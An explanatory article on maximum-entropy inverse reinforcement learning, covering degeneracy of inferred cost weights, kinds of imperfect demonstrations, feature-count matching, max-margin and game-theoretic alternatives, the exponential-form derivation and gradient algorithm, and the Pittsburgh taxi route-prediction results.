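# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: how it recovers cost weights and where it fails when demonstrations are imperfect

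## Inferring a person's costs from their behaviour

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a statistical method for inferring a person's trade-offs from records of their behaviour. The input is a set of examples, such as the routes a driver took over several weeks. The output is a number for each thing the driver might care about (minutes, turns, miles of motorway), giving its relative importance. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the method and tried it on the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh.

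Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward, meaning a score for each outcome, from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. The reward is easy to write for chess, where a win can score 1 and a loss −1, but hard to write for driving. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as an example of a task in which people balance several aims and nobody can easily specify how much weight each should get. Economists have studied much the same problem since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that the two have arrived at similar mathematics.

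### A driver choosing a route

Both fields describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the person can be in, the actions available in each state, a rule for which state follows each action, and a cost for what happens along the way. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. In the Pittsburgh study, the states were more than 300,000 road segments, and the actions were the 900,000 possible moves from one segment to another at an intersection. The rule was deterministic, since a left turn at a given corner always leads to the same street. In other problems, the outcome of an action is partly random (a robot's wheel may slip), so the rule gives a probability for each possible next state.

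A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, here one complete trip. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of the person whose costs the researcher wants to infer. A feature is a measurable quantity that may matter to that person, and its feature count is its total along a trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 counts: miles on each type of road, miles in each speed class and lane class, and the number of times the driver went straight, left, right, hard left or hard right.

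Cost weights turn these counts into a single number. If f₁(ξ), f₂(ξ) and so on are the feature counts of a trajectory ξ, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, then

cost(ξ) = w₁f₁(ξ) + w₂f₂(ξ) + … = w·f(ξ)

A higher cost is worse, so a positive weight means the person wants less of that feature. Much of the literature instead uses rewards, with weights θ = −w and a person who wants θ·f to be large. Using the formula also means assuming that the tenth turn bothers the driver exactly as much as the first. A modeller who doubts this has to add another feature.

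Take a made-up commute with three possible routes and two features, minutes and turns.

| Route | Minutes | Turns | Cost if a turn counts as 30 seconds | Cost if a turn counts as 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 20 | 2 | 21 | 22 |
| Back streets | 16 | 8 | 20 | 24 |
| River road | 22 | 5 | 24.5 | 27 |

A driver who counts each turn as half a minute should take the back streets, and one who counts it as a full minute should take the ring road. Finding the best route from known weights is the forward problem, and for a road network it is ordinary route planning.

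### Many weights fit the same behaviour

Now suppose the weights are unknown and the driver takes the ring road every day. If a turn costs c minutes, the ring road beats the back streets when 20 + 2c is less than 16 + 8c, so c must be more than two-thirds of a minute, or 40 seconds. The ring road beats the river road at any c. The driver's behaviour is perfectly consistent, but it shows only that a turn costs this driver more than 40 seconds, which could be 45 seconds or ten minutes.

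A worse problem is that if both weights are zero, every route costs nothing, so every route is optimal, including the one the driver took. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced this inference problem to machine learning in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They identified degeneracy, the existence of a large set of reward functions that make the observed behaviour optimal, as a key issue. Arora and Doshi (2018) list it first among the field's difficulties in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

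More data of the same sort does not always narrow down the weights. Suppose we add a third feature, the net height gained on each stretch of road, with descents counted as negative. Over a whole trip, these gains add up to the height of the destination minus the height of the start, which is the same for every route between the two. The weight on net height can therefore take any value without changing which route the person chooses. Rawat and Rust give the general form, in which each state is assigned an arbitrary number. Adding the (discounted) expected number of the next state minus the number of the present state to the cost of every step leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

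When several sets of weights explain a person's behaviour equally well, the choice between them matters once the environment changes. Suppose the city opens a tunnel, and the trip through it takes 17 minutes and four turns. A driver who treats a turn as equivalent to 60 seconds of travel will switch to the tunnel, while one who treats it as equivalent to two minutes will stay on the ring road (the two routes break even at 90 seconds), even though both values fitted the old commute perfectly. Observing the same person in a changed environment is therefore also the main way to narrow the range of possible weights. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that behaviour in two environments determines the reward up to a constant, provided actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two.

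With only one environment, the researcher needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This rule is sensible for a driver who takes the best route every day, but much less sensible for most real drivers, who don't always do so.

### Predicting people and doing well by their standards

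People want learned weights for two purposes, and the test of success is different for each.

One use of inferred costs is to predict what people will do. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used taxi drivers' route preferences to predict a driver's decision at the next intersection, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a partly completed trip. Arora and Doshi add other cases, such as predicting how pedestrians will move. These predictions are tested against what people go on to do. In the original Pittsburgh experiment, the most likely route under the maximum-entropy weights shared 78.8% of its distance, on average, with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected travel time.

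The other purpose is to produce behaviour that is good by the person's own standards, such as a route worth recommending. In an early and well-known case from Arora and Doshi's survey, researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres. The largest published application, according to Rawat and Rust, is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

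When people make mistakes, predicting their choices differs from recommending good ones. Suppose the driver above takes the ring road on four days out of five and on the fifth, not paying attention, ends up on the river road. A good prediction gives the river road a probability of about one in five, but a good recommendation never includes it. Matching the week's average doesn't solve the problem either, because that average, 20.4 minutes and 2.6 turns, is worse than the ring road on both features. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, object more generally that when the quality of demonstrations varies widely, a system can match or even beat their average and still do badly compared with the good ones.

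The same set of weights may be reliable for predicting a person's behaviour but not for deciding how to act, so any claim that a method "works" should specify the purpose.

### How demonstrations go wrong

"Imperfect demonstration" covers at least four different things, and they call for different remedies.

Random error is the scatter around what a person was trying to do, such as a missed exit or a cursor moved slightly past its target. These errors raise the average cost of the demonstrations and do not cancel out as more data is collected, because a missed exit adds to a trip's cost, while no error can bring the cost below that of the lowest-cost route.

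Rare outliers are demonstrations far worse than the rest, such as a driver who gets thoroughly lost or a GPS trace that jumps across town. Researchers usually delete them. Ziebart and colleagues discarded roughly 30% of the trips in the Pittsburgh data as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. Cleaning on this scale involves a lot of judgement, and Ziebart and other co-authors wrote in the 2022 paper that it "can become more art than science".

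Systematic bias is an error that goes the same way every time. A driver who wrongly believes that a certain bridge is always jammed will avoid it on every trip. Observing more trips makes the avoidance clearer, but we can't tell from the routes alone whether the driver holds a false belief about the bridge or dislikes bridges. Researchers have modelled particular human biases, mostly from simple laboratory tasks, but Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that choosing the right model automatically is impossible in general without strong assumptions.

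Demonstrators can have different trade-offs without making mistakes. One commuter takes the ring road because they hate turns, another takes the back streets because they are in a hurry, and each is right by their own weights. Fitting one set of weights to both can cause problems, but it is common practice. The Pittsburgh study pooled 25 drivers to learn what it called their collective utility function, and Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, note that many methods implicitly assume a single expert. Pooling can be harmless. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, proved that if the teachers' weights are random perturbations of one underlying set, then methods that match average feature counts give behaviour that is close to optimal for that set. The proof depends on the teachers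 being like-minded, so it does not cover a group in which half the drivers hate turns and the other half do not mind them.

Some behaviour fits none of these descriptions neatly. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from the theory that people often settle for what is acceptable to them, by standards that are personal and may change over time. A commuter who takes any route under 25 minutes, for example, is not slipping, lost or misinformed. In the data, the commuter's choices look like random error on some days and like a different trade-off on others. Real recordings usually mix all these kinds of behaviour, and a GPS log doesn't show whether a driver got lost or was in no hurry.

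### Comparing trajectories without knowing the weights

If the weights are uncertain and may differ between people, it helps to have a way of calling one trajectory better than another that does not depend on them. Pareto dominance, a notion from economics and multi-objective optimisation, is one. A trajectory Pareto-dominates another if it is no worse on every cost feature:

fₖ(ξ) ≤ fₖ(ξ′) for every feature k

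The ring road dominates the river road because it is faster (20 minutes against 22) and has fewer turns (two against five). Neither the ring road nor the back streets dominates the other, because the back streets are faster but have more turns. Which of those two is better depends on how the driver weighs time against turns.

Ziebart and colleagues state as a theorem that if ξ dominates a demonstration ξ′, then ξ costs no more than ξ′ under the demonstrator's own weights, provided none is negative. Each difference fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ′) is zero or less, and because the weights are non-negative, the weighted sum of these differences is also zero or less. The guarantee holds even if every demonstrator has different weights.

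The inference is only as good as its list of features. If a driver takes the river road for the view, the choice looks like a mistake only because the list leaves out the view.

A trajectory that no other trajectory dominates may still not be optimal under any weights. For example, none of the three routes in the table dominates a fourth route over the bridge that takes 19 minutes and has six turns. But the bridge route beats the ring road only if a turn costs less than 15 seconds, and it beats the back streets only if a turn costs more than 90 seconds. Both conditions can't hold at once, so no weights make it the lowest-cost route.

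Dominance also shows how imperfect demonstrations can ruin the search for weights. Suppose the record contains a single trip by the river road, and the researcher requires every recorded trip to be optimal. Then 22w₁ + 5w₂ can be no more than 20w₁ + 2w₂, so 2w₁ + 3w₂ can be no more than zero. If the weights are non-negative, both must be zero. The careless trip therefore reduces too many possible answers to a single useless one. Abbeel and Ng's approach avoids this by not requiring any particular demonstration to be optimal. It requires only that the learned behaviour match the demonstrations' average feature counts, and the maximum-entropy principle then selects one of the many distributions over trajectories that do.

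## Matching average feature counts

The case for matching averages rests on a short theorem. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stated it for rewards, and it carries over to costs with a change of sign. Take N demonstrations ξ̃₁, ξ̃₂ and so on, and write f̄ for their average feature counts. Suppose an imitator picks trajectories ξ at random in such a way that the expected counts equal that average:

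E[fₖ(ξ)] = f̄ₖ for every feature k

If the true cost of a trajectory is w·f(ξ), then the imitator's expected cost equals the average cost of the demonstrations, whatever the weights w are. The proof takes two lines:

E[w·f(ξ)] = w·E[f(ξ)] = w·f̄

w·f̄ = the average of w·f(ξ̃ᵢ) over the N demonstrations

Both lines use the fact that the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. If the imitator's expected counts are only within a distance ε of f̄, the two costs still differ by at most ε, provided the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

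Ziebart and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that matching is also necessary. For example, an imitator that averages more turns than the demonstrators does worse for someone who cares only about avoiding turns.

The theorem makes finding the true weights unnecessary, and Abbeel and Ng say their algorithm may never find them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, still presents the result in this form. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses the same step to prove that an imitator's behaviour is an equilibrium in a very large population whose members respond to one another.

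In practice, the researcher has to estimate the demonstrators' average from a sample. With ten features, Abbeel and Ng's worst-case bound requires about 12,000 demonstrations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most a tenth of the largest possible cost. Their driving experiment used one two-minute drive for each of five styles. In the "nasty" style, the teacher tried to hit as many cars as possible. The teacher was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learned driver 13.3%. Lane use matched less closely (the teacher spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, the learned driver 32%), but the algorithm had clearly learned the style.

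### Many distributions match the same average

Suppose a driver can choose between three routes that differ only in having 0, 1 or 2 extra turns, and the demonstrations average 0.5 extra turns. Choosing the routes with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) matches this average, and so does choosing them with probabilities (0.75, 0, 0.25). Every mixture of these two distributions also matches.

By the theorem, all of these distributions have the same average cost for the driver, so the choice among them does not matter to someone who only wants behaviour as good as the demonstrations. It matters a great deal for prediction, because the driver never takes the two-turn route under one distribution and takes it one day in four under the other.

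Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does not settle the question. It starts from an arbitrary policy (a rule for choosing actions) and looks for weights under which the demonstrators beat every policy found so far by the largest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats until the margin is negligible. To match the demonstrations' average feature counts, it mixes the policies by choosing one at random at the start of each trip.

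Run on the three routes, this procedure gives an answer that depends on where it starts:

- Starting from the one-turn route, it finds that the demonstrators make fewer turns, adds the no-turn route and mixes the two equally, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0).
- Starting from the no-turn route, it finds that the demonstrators make more turns, adds the two-turn route and arrives at (0.75, 0, 0.25).

In both cases, the last weight the method computes is zero. This ambiguity was Ziebart and colleagues' main objection to the method and their reason for using maximum entropy.

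### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the cost is linear in the feature counts, that the features include everything that matters, and that all the demonstrators share one fixed set of weights. Its conclusion is useful only if the demonstrators' average is worth matching.

Matching the average number of turns guarantees the same expected cost only if cost is linear in turns. Suppose the driver's cost is instead the square of the number of turns, so the three routes cost 0, 1 and 4. With route probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) the expected cost is 0.5, and with (0.75, 0, 0.25) it is 1, although both average half a turn. Adding squared turns to the features fixes this. If the driver split the days equally between the first two routes, only (0.5, 0.5, 0) now matches.

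Linearity is less restrictive than it sounds because a feature can be any quantity the researcher can compute. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, assumes linear rewards but allows features that are either designed by hand or already learned by a model. Small departures from linearity also add limited error, though it accumulates over long trajectories. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, put the extra error at 2r/(1 − γ), where r is the largest error in the cost of a single step and γ is the discount factor, which makes each step count for less than the one before. With γ = 0.99, the extra error is 200 times r.

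A person may also care about how much the cost varies from trip to trip. A commuter with a train to catch would rather spend 20 minutes every day than 10 or 30 at random, and matching average minutes ignores the difference. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, propose matching the whole distribution of total rewards. This is harder because the imitator may have to act on the reward it has accumulated so far as well as on its present state. They prove that in one three-step problem, with totals between 0 and 3, every policy that ignores the past misses the expert's distribution by at least 0.5 in Wasserstein distance (the average amount by which the totals would have to shift to match).

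The theorem assumes that the feature list includes everything the driver cares about. Suppose the driver avoids the two-turn route entirely because it passes a school. If the list contains only turns, the route probabilities (0.75, 0, 0.25) still count as a match, and the imitator drives past the school one day in four. The theorem doesn't limit the resulting loss, because the driver's aversion to passing the school could be arbitrarily strong.

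The obvious precaution is to include every feature that might matter. More features require more demonstrations, but irrelevant ones need not do much harm. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) reports a simulated test in which its method beat the baseline even when the learner had two or five features whose true weights were zero. In another run, the experimenters fixed three weights at 1 when the true values were 8, 3 and 8, and performance barely changed. Those three features varied least in the data, so the result may not hold in an environment where they vary more.

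An imitator that matches average feature counts can still do worse than the demonstrators if they don't share the same weights. In the commute example, a driver who counts a turn as 60 seconds takes the ring road, and one who counts it as 30 seconds takes the back streets. Measured by each driver's own weights, these trips cost 22 and 20, an average of 21. An imitator that takes each route half the time matches both average minutes and average turns, but its expected cost is 23 to the first driver and 20.5 to the second, an average of 21.75. It does worse for both drivers because half the time it takes the route that driver considers worse. Ziebart and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, consider different weights for each demonstration more realistic than fixed ones, since people act on information that the model leaves out.

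Because the theorem gives an equality, an imitator that matches the expert's average feature counts does no worse than the expert, but also no better. Syed and Schapire remark that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee means doing almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly". A driver who dislikes turns does best to take the no-turn route every day, yet a matching imitator must still average half a turn. Poor demonstrations also distort the weights that a researcher infers from the average.

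### Requiring the demonstrated route to win

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, gave up matching averages and looked for weights under which the demonstrated trajectory is clearly the cheapest. For each demonstration ξ̃ they ask that

w·f(ξ̃) ≤ w·f(ξ) − L(ξ) for every alternative ξ

Here L(ξ) measures how much the alternative differs from the demonstration, for example by counting the places it visits that the demonstrator did not. The required margin is therefore larger for a very different route than for a similar one. Real demonstrations rarely satisfy all these conditions, so the method allows violations and minimises the average violation plus a penalty on the size of the weights.

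The learning procedure uses a route planner to find the trajectory that minimises w·f(ξ) − L(ξ) under the current weights. It then raises the weights on features that this trajectory has more of than the demonstration, and lowers them on features that it has less of. This lets the researcher use fast existing planners and combine demonstrations from many maps. In one test, Ratliff and colleagues trained the planner on a single path drawn on a satellite image. When the path followed a road, the planner kept to roads in a region it had not seen, and when the path kept to the trees, so did the planner.

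The method works well when some set of weights makes the demonstrations clearly best, and the main bound on its errors assumes that such weights exist. In the three-route example, they don't exist if the driver alternates between the no-turn and the one-turn route. Let w be the cost of a turn, and let L be 1 for any route other than the one taken that day. For w between 0 and 1, the violation is 1 − w on a no-turn day and 1 + w on a one-turn day. The average is 1 throughout this range and higher outside it. The penalty on the size of the weights therefore sets w to zero, which makes all three routes equally good.

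If the driver takes the one-turn route slightly less than half the time, w becomes positive and the predicted route has no turns on any day. A small change in the record thus changes the answer from indifference to a firm preference. Ziebart and colleagues identified this weakness in 2008 and noted that it arises often, either because people behave imperfectly or because the model leaves something out. The effect on real data can be moderate. In the Pittsburgh taxi test, the routes predicted by maximum margin planning shared 75.3% of their distance with the drivers' actual routes, about midway between the fastest-route baseline and the maximum-entropy model. Maximum margin planning also doesn't give the probability of a route.

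### Using what is known about the signs

Syed and Schapire kept the average as a benchmark and tried to beat it. They assume that the researcher knows which way each feature counts. In terms of costs, every weight is zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. They then set up a game in which the imitator chooses a distribution over policies and an opponent chooses the weights that make the imitator look worst against the demonstrators:

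v = max over policies, min over weights, of w·(f̄ − E[f(ξ)])

The opponent's best choice is to put all the weight on the feature where the imitator improves least, so the imitator maximises its smallest improvement over the demonstrators' average. The value v cannot be negative, because copying the demonstrators would give an improvement of zero on every feature. When v is positive, the imitator beats the average under every allowed choice of weights.

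The commuter who strays onto the river road one day in five would save an average of 0.4 minutes and 0.6 turns by always taking the ring road. Taking the back streets on 2% of days and the ring road on the rest makes both savings 0.48, the highest the smaller saving can be. This mix hedges against not knowing the weights, but the 2% depends on the units, because a minute and a turn count equally in the game. Syed and Schapire put their features on a common scale beforehand.

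Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights on the features. It then repeatedly finds the best policy for the current weights and shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does badly. Its final output is a mixture of all the policies it has found. They compared it with Abbeel and Ng's matching algorithm in a driving simulator, using a fast teacher who was indifferent to collisions and a bad one who drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

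| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast teacher | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Matching the fast teacher | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game, fast teacher | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad teacher | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Matching the bad teacher | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game, bad teacher | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game, no teacher | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are the same. With a bad teacher, the good driving came from the prior knowledge that speed is good and collisions are bad, and the demonstrations added nothing visible in these figures. Such knowledge is easy to supply for collisions but harder for a feature such as motorway miles, which some drivers seek out and others avoid. The assumption that collisions are bad would also be wrong for Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver, who wanted to collide. The result also doesn't predict what the teacher will do next,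 because the game is designed to drop the teacher's mistakes.

When the sign of a feature is unknown, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. If we do this for every feature, no imitator can improve on all of them, because any gain on a feature is a loss on its negative. The value of the game falls to zero, and the imitator has to match the averages again. In the three-route case, this makes (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.75, 0, 0.25) equally good solutions.

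## The maximum-entropy distribution and the weights that define it

In the example of three routes with 0, 1 and 2 extra turns, many distributions match the demonstrated average of half a turn. If t is the probability of the two-turn route, they are

(0.5 + t, 0.5 − 2t, t), with t anywhere from 0 to 0.25

The maximum-entropy principle, which Jaynes proposed in 1957, picks the most random distribution that fits what is known. The measure of randomness is entropy:

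H(p) = −Σ p(ξ) ln p(ξ), summed over all trajectories ξ

Entropy is zero when one trajectory is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Here it is 0.69 at t = 0, peaks at 0.90 at t = 0.116, and falls to 0.56 at t = 0.25.

Ziebart and colleagues chose this rule because any other choice would favor some routes in a way the average does not imply. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) mentions a second justification, based on a game. A forecaster announces a distribution, and an adversary then picks the true one from all those with the right average. The forecaster's loss is −ln of the probability the forecast gave to the route the driver takes. The maximum-entropy forecast has the smallest worst-case expected loss. In the example, its expected loss is 0.90 whichever matching distribution the adversary picks. A forecast of (0.5,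 0.5, 0) has an infinite loss if the driver takes the two-turn route.

### Deriving the exponential form

Suppose that every action has a certain outcome, as on a road map. (When outcomes are random, the entropy has to be causal entropy, which leaves out the randomness of the world.) The task is to maximise H(p) while matching every average feature count and keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. The standard technique is to attach a number, a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint and combine everything into one expression:

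L = −Σ p(ξ) ln p(ξ) − Σₖ wₖ(Σ p(ξ)fₖ(ξ) − f̄ₖ) − μ(Σ p(ξ) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(ξ) is zero:

−ln p(ξ) − 1 − w·f(ξ) − μ = 0

Solving for p(ξ) gives exp(−w·f(ξ)) times a constant that is the same for every trajectory. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the result is

p(ξ) = exp(−w·f(ξ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(−w·f(ξ))

The normalising sum Z is called the partition function. All these probabilities are positive, so the problem needs no separate constraint to rule out negative ones. Only one distribution reaches the maximum, because entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear.

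The cost weights arise in the derivation as the multipliers on the matching constraints, without any assumption that the driver has such weights. Each weight is also the rate at which the greatest attainable entropy rises with the demonstrated average of its feature. The weight is zero if that average equals what a completely random driver would produce. Ziebart and colleagues gave the result in this cost form in a short abstract and pointed out that the most likely trajectory minimises w·f.

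For the three routes, write x = exp(−w), where w is the cost of one turn. The probabilities are then proportional to 1, x and x², and matching the average requires

(x + 2x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 0.5

This simplifies to 3x² + x − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is x = 0.434. The weight is therefore w = −ln 0.434 = 0.834, and the route probabilities are 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116.

The formula can also serve as a theory of how people behave, called the Boltzmann noise model. In this model, people usually choose low-cost trajectories, and the probability of a trajectory falls exponentially with its cost, as the probability of a state in physics falls exponentially with its energy. Two routes of equal cost are equally likely, and a route that costs 1 more than another is 2.72 times less likely, whether the costs are 2 and 3 or 102 and 103. Real errors need not follow this pattern. But unlike a model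 that requires every demonstration to be optimal, this one allows for an occasional bad trip because, as Gleave and Toyer point out, it gives every possible trajectory some probability.

### The same weights from maximum likelihood

Suppose the driver really does choose routes with probability exp(−w·f)/Z, and the researcher wants the weights that make the recorded trips most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

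ℓ(w) = −w·f̄ − ln Z(w)

Differentiating ln Z with respect to wₖ gives −E[fₖ], where the expectation is under the current weights, so the gradient is

∂ℓ/∂wₖ = E[fₖ] − f̄ₖ

This is the expected feature count minus the demonstrated one. At the maximum it is zero for every feature, which is the feature-matching condition again. Substituting the exponential form into L gives w·f̄ + ln Z(w), which is −ℓ(w), so finding the multipliers and maximising the likelihood give the same weights. Gleave and Toyer prove the corresponding result for random outcomes.

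The gradient also gives a simple learning rule. If the model expects more turns than the demonstrations contain, turns must be costlier than it assumes, so the weight goes up. At w = 0 all three routes are equally likely and the expected number of turns is 1. The demonstrated average is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.5. Adding the full gradient at each step gives:

| Steps taken | w | No turn | One turn | Two turns | Expected turns | Gradient |
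|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 0.680 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.567 | 0.287 | 0.146 | 0.579 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.758 | 0.592 | 0.278 | 0.130 | 0.538 | 0.038 |
| Limit | 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 0.500 | 0 |

The matrix of second derivatives of ℓ is minus the covariance matrix of the feature counts, so ℓ is concave and any local maximum is also a global maximum.

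Maximum likelihood also works when the cost is not a weighted sum of features, for example when a neural network computes it. Gleave and Toyer note that such a model loses the maximum-entropy justification, although it still seems to work well in practice.

### Computing the gradient on a large map

The gradient requires the expected feature counts, and listing every route through a city to compute them is hopeless. The number of routes grows exponentially with their length. The 2008 algorithm avoids the list by working one road segment at a time. For a deterministic map and a single destination, it goes as follows:

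1. **Backward pass.** Set Z = 1 at the destination. For each move a from segment s to segment s′, compute Zₐ = exp(−cost of the step) × Z at s′, and add these up over the moves available at s to get Zₛ. After enough repetitions, Zₛ is the sum of exp(−cost) over all routes from s to the destination, up to a chosen length.
2. **Local action probabilities.** The probability of move a at segment s is Zₐ/Zₛ.
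3. **Forward pass.** Start with probability 1 on the first segment and use the move probabilities to spread it over the map, step by step.
4. **Visit frequencies.** Add up each segment's probability over all the steps. Multiplying these frequencies by the segments' features gives the expected feature counts.

The researcher then updates the weights and starts again.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published algorithm only approximates the visit frequencies, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. Most implementations online had copied the approximation. Their exact version tracks the number of steps and, for each step, multiplies the total weight of all the ways to reach a segment by the total weight of all the ways to continue from it. It also handles demonstrations of different lengths. In their experiments, it recovered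 rewards better, although they say that approximate methods are often good enough for prediction.

Z can be infinite on a map with loops, because a driver could circle the block any number of times and Z has to include all of these trips. Suppose there are three ways to continue at every junction and each step costs c. The number of routes with n steps grows like 3ⁿ, while the weight of each shrinks like exp(−cn). If c is below ln 3, or about 1.10, the sum is infinite and the distribution does not exist. Ziebart and colleagues note that this can happen even when every step has a positive cost, but that the maximum-entropy weights avoid the problem as long as the demonstrated trips end after finitely many steps.

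### Choosing whole routes or one turn at a time

Earlier inverse reinforcement learning models also used exponential probabilities, but applied them to single actions. In these action-based models, the probability of a move depends on the cost of the best route that begins with it. Ziebart and colleagues compare them with the maximum-entropy model on a map with three equally costly routes from A to B. Route 3 leaves A on its own road, while routes 1 and 2 share a road out of A and split later.

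The action-based model compares the two roads out of A by the cost of the best route along each. These costs are equal, so each road gets 50%. Routes 1 and 2 split the shared road's half, getting 25% each. In the maximum-entropy model, two routes along the shared road contribute to Z and only one along the other road does, so the shared road gets two-thirds and each route gets one-third.

Label bias means giving less probability to routes that pass through places with many branches. It can make the lowest-cost route less likely than a higher-cost one, and it makes a route's probability depend on the direction of travel. The maximum-entropy model instead counts routes, which causes a different problem. If the city opens a side street that creates a near copy of route 1, the shared road's probability rises from two-thirds to three-quarters, although the driver has gained no real alternative.

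### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues used the Pittsburgh taxi data to compare how well the models predict real drivers. The GPS records of the 25 drivers covered 12 weeks, more than 100,000 miles and over 3,000 hours of driving. They split the records into about 13,000 trips, ending a trip wherever a taxi stopped for long enough. After cleaning the data, they trained the models on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403. The weights on the 22 features were the same for every destination. To save time and limit loops, they fitted the weights within a fixed class of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones.

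Each model received the start and end of a test trip and had to predict the route:

| Model | Average distance shared with the actual route | Trips with at least 90% of distance shared | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
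| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model was significantly better on every measure at the 1% level. In shared distance, however, it beat the action-based model by only about one percentage point, while it beat the fastest route by more than six. Most of the gain therefore came from learning costs with some probabilistic model, and only a little from choosing the maximum-entropy one.

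The difference in log-probability is larger. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum-entropy model gave a typical route a probability of about 1 in 940, while the action-based model gave it about 1 in 2,700. (The paper describes these as training trips in one place and withheld trips in another.)

On average, the predictions matched 78.79% of the distance travelled, and they came within 10% of the actual route on only about half of the trips. Rawat and Rust misstate this result when they summarise it as correctly predicting nearly 80% of paths.

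The study tests prediction. It does not show that the weights are the drivers' true trade-offs, which were unknown, or that the predicted routes were good.

The same calculation can also predict where a driver is going. Suppose a taxi has gone from A to B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each destination is proportional to its prior probability times

Z(from B to the destination) / Z(from A to the destination)

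The backward pass computes both quantities. If B is well out of the way for a destination, the ratio is small. In the paper's example, a taxi is heading west, which almost rules out three destinations in the east. Which of the other two is more likely depends mainly on how often drivers go to each.

### What the size of the weights means

Under the Boltzmann noise model, the relative probability of two trajectories depends only on the difference in their costs:

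p(ξ)/p(ξ′) = exp(w·f(ξ′) − w·f(ξ))

The ratios between the weights describe the driver's trade-offs. If a turn has the same weight as a minute, the driver will accept up to an extra minute to avoid a turn. These ratios also determine how the routes rank, and therefore which route is most likely. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves the ranking unchanged but changes how consistently the driver follows it.

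The commuter from the first example can take the ring road (20 minutes, 2 turns), the back streets (16 minutes, 8 turns) or the river road (22 minutes, 5 turns). If a turn counts as one minute, the predictions are:

| Weight per minute and per turn | Ring road | Back streets | River road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 1% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

A perfect optimiser behaves the same way under all three sets of weights. Gleave and Toyer also note that rescaling a reward does not change the optimal policy but makes a maximum-entropy policy more or less random.

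Economists often write the probability as proportional to exp(−cost/σ), where σ measures noise. Behaviour depends only on the weights divided by σ. The method sets σ to 1, so a small weight may mean that the driver cares little about turns or that the driver chooses carelessly. We can't tell which explains the 0.834 in the three-route example, because there is no second feature to compare turns with. For the same reason, if one driver's weight is 0.8 per turn and another's is 0.4, the first doesn't necessarily dislike turns more. If both models also include minutes, the researcher can compare the drivers' ratios of turn weight to minute weight.

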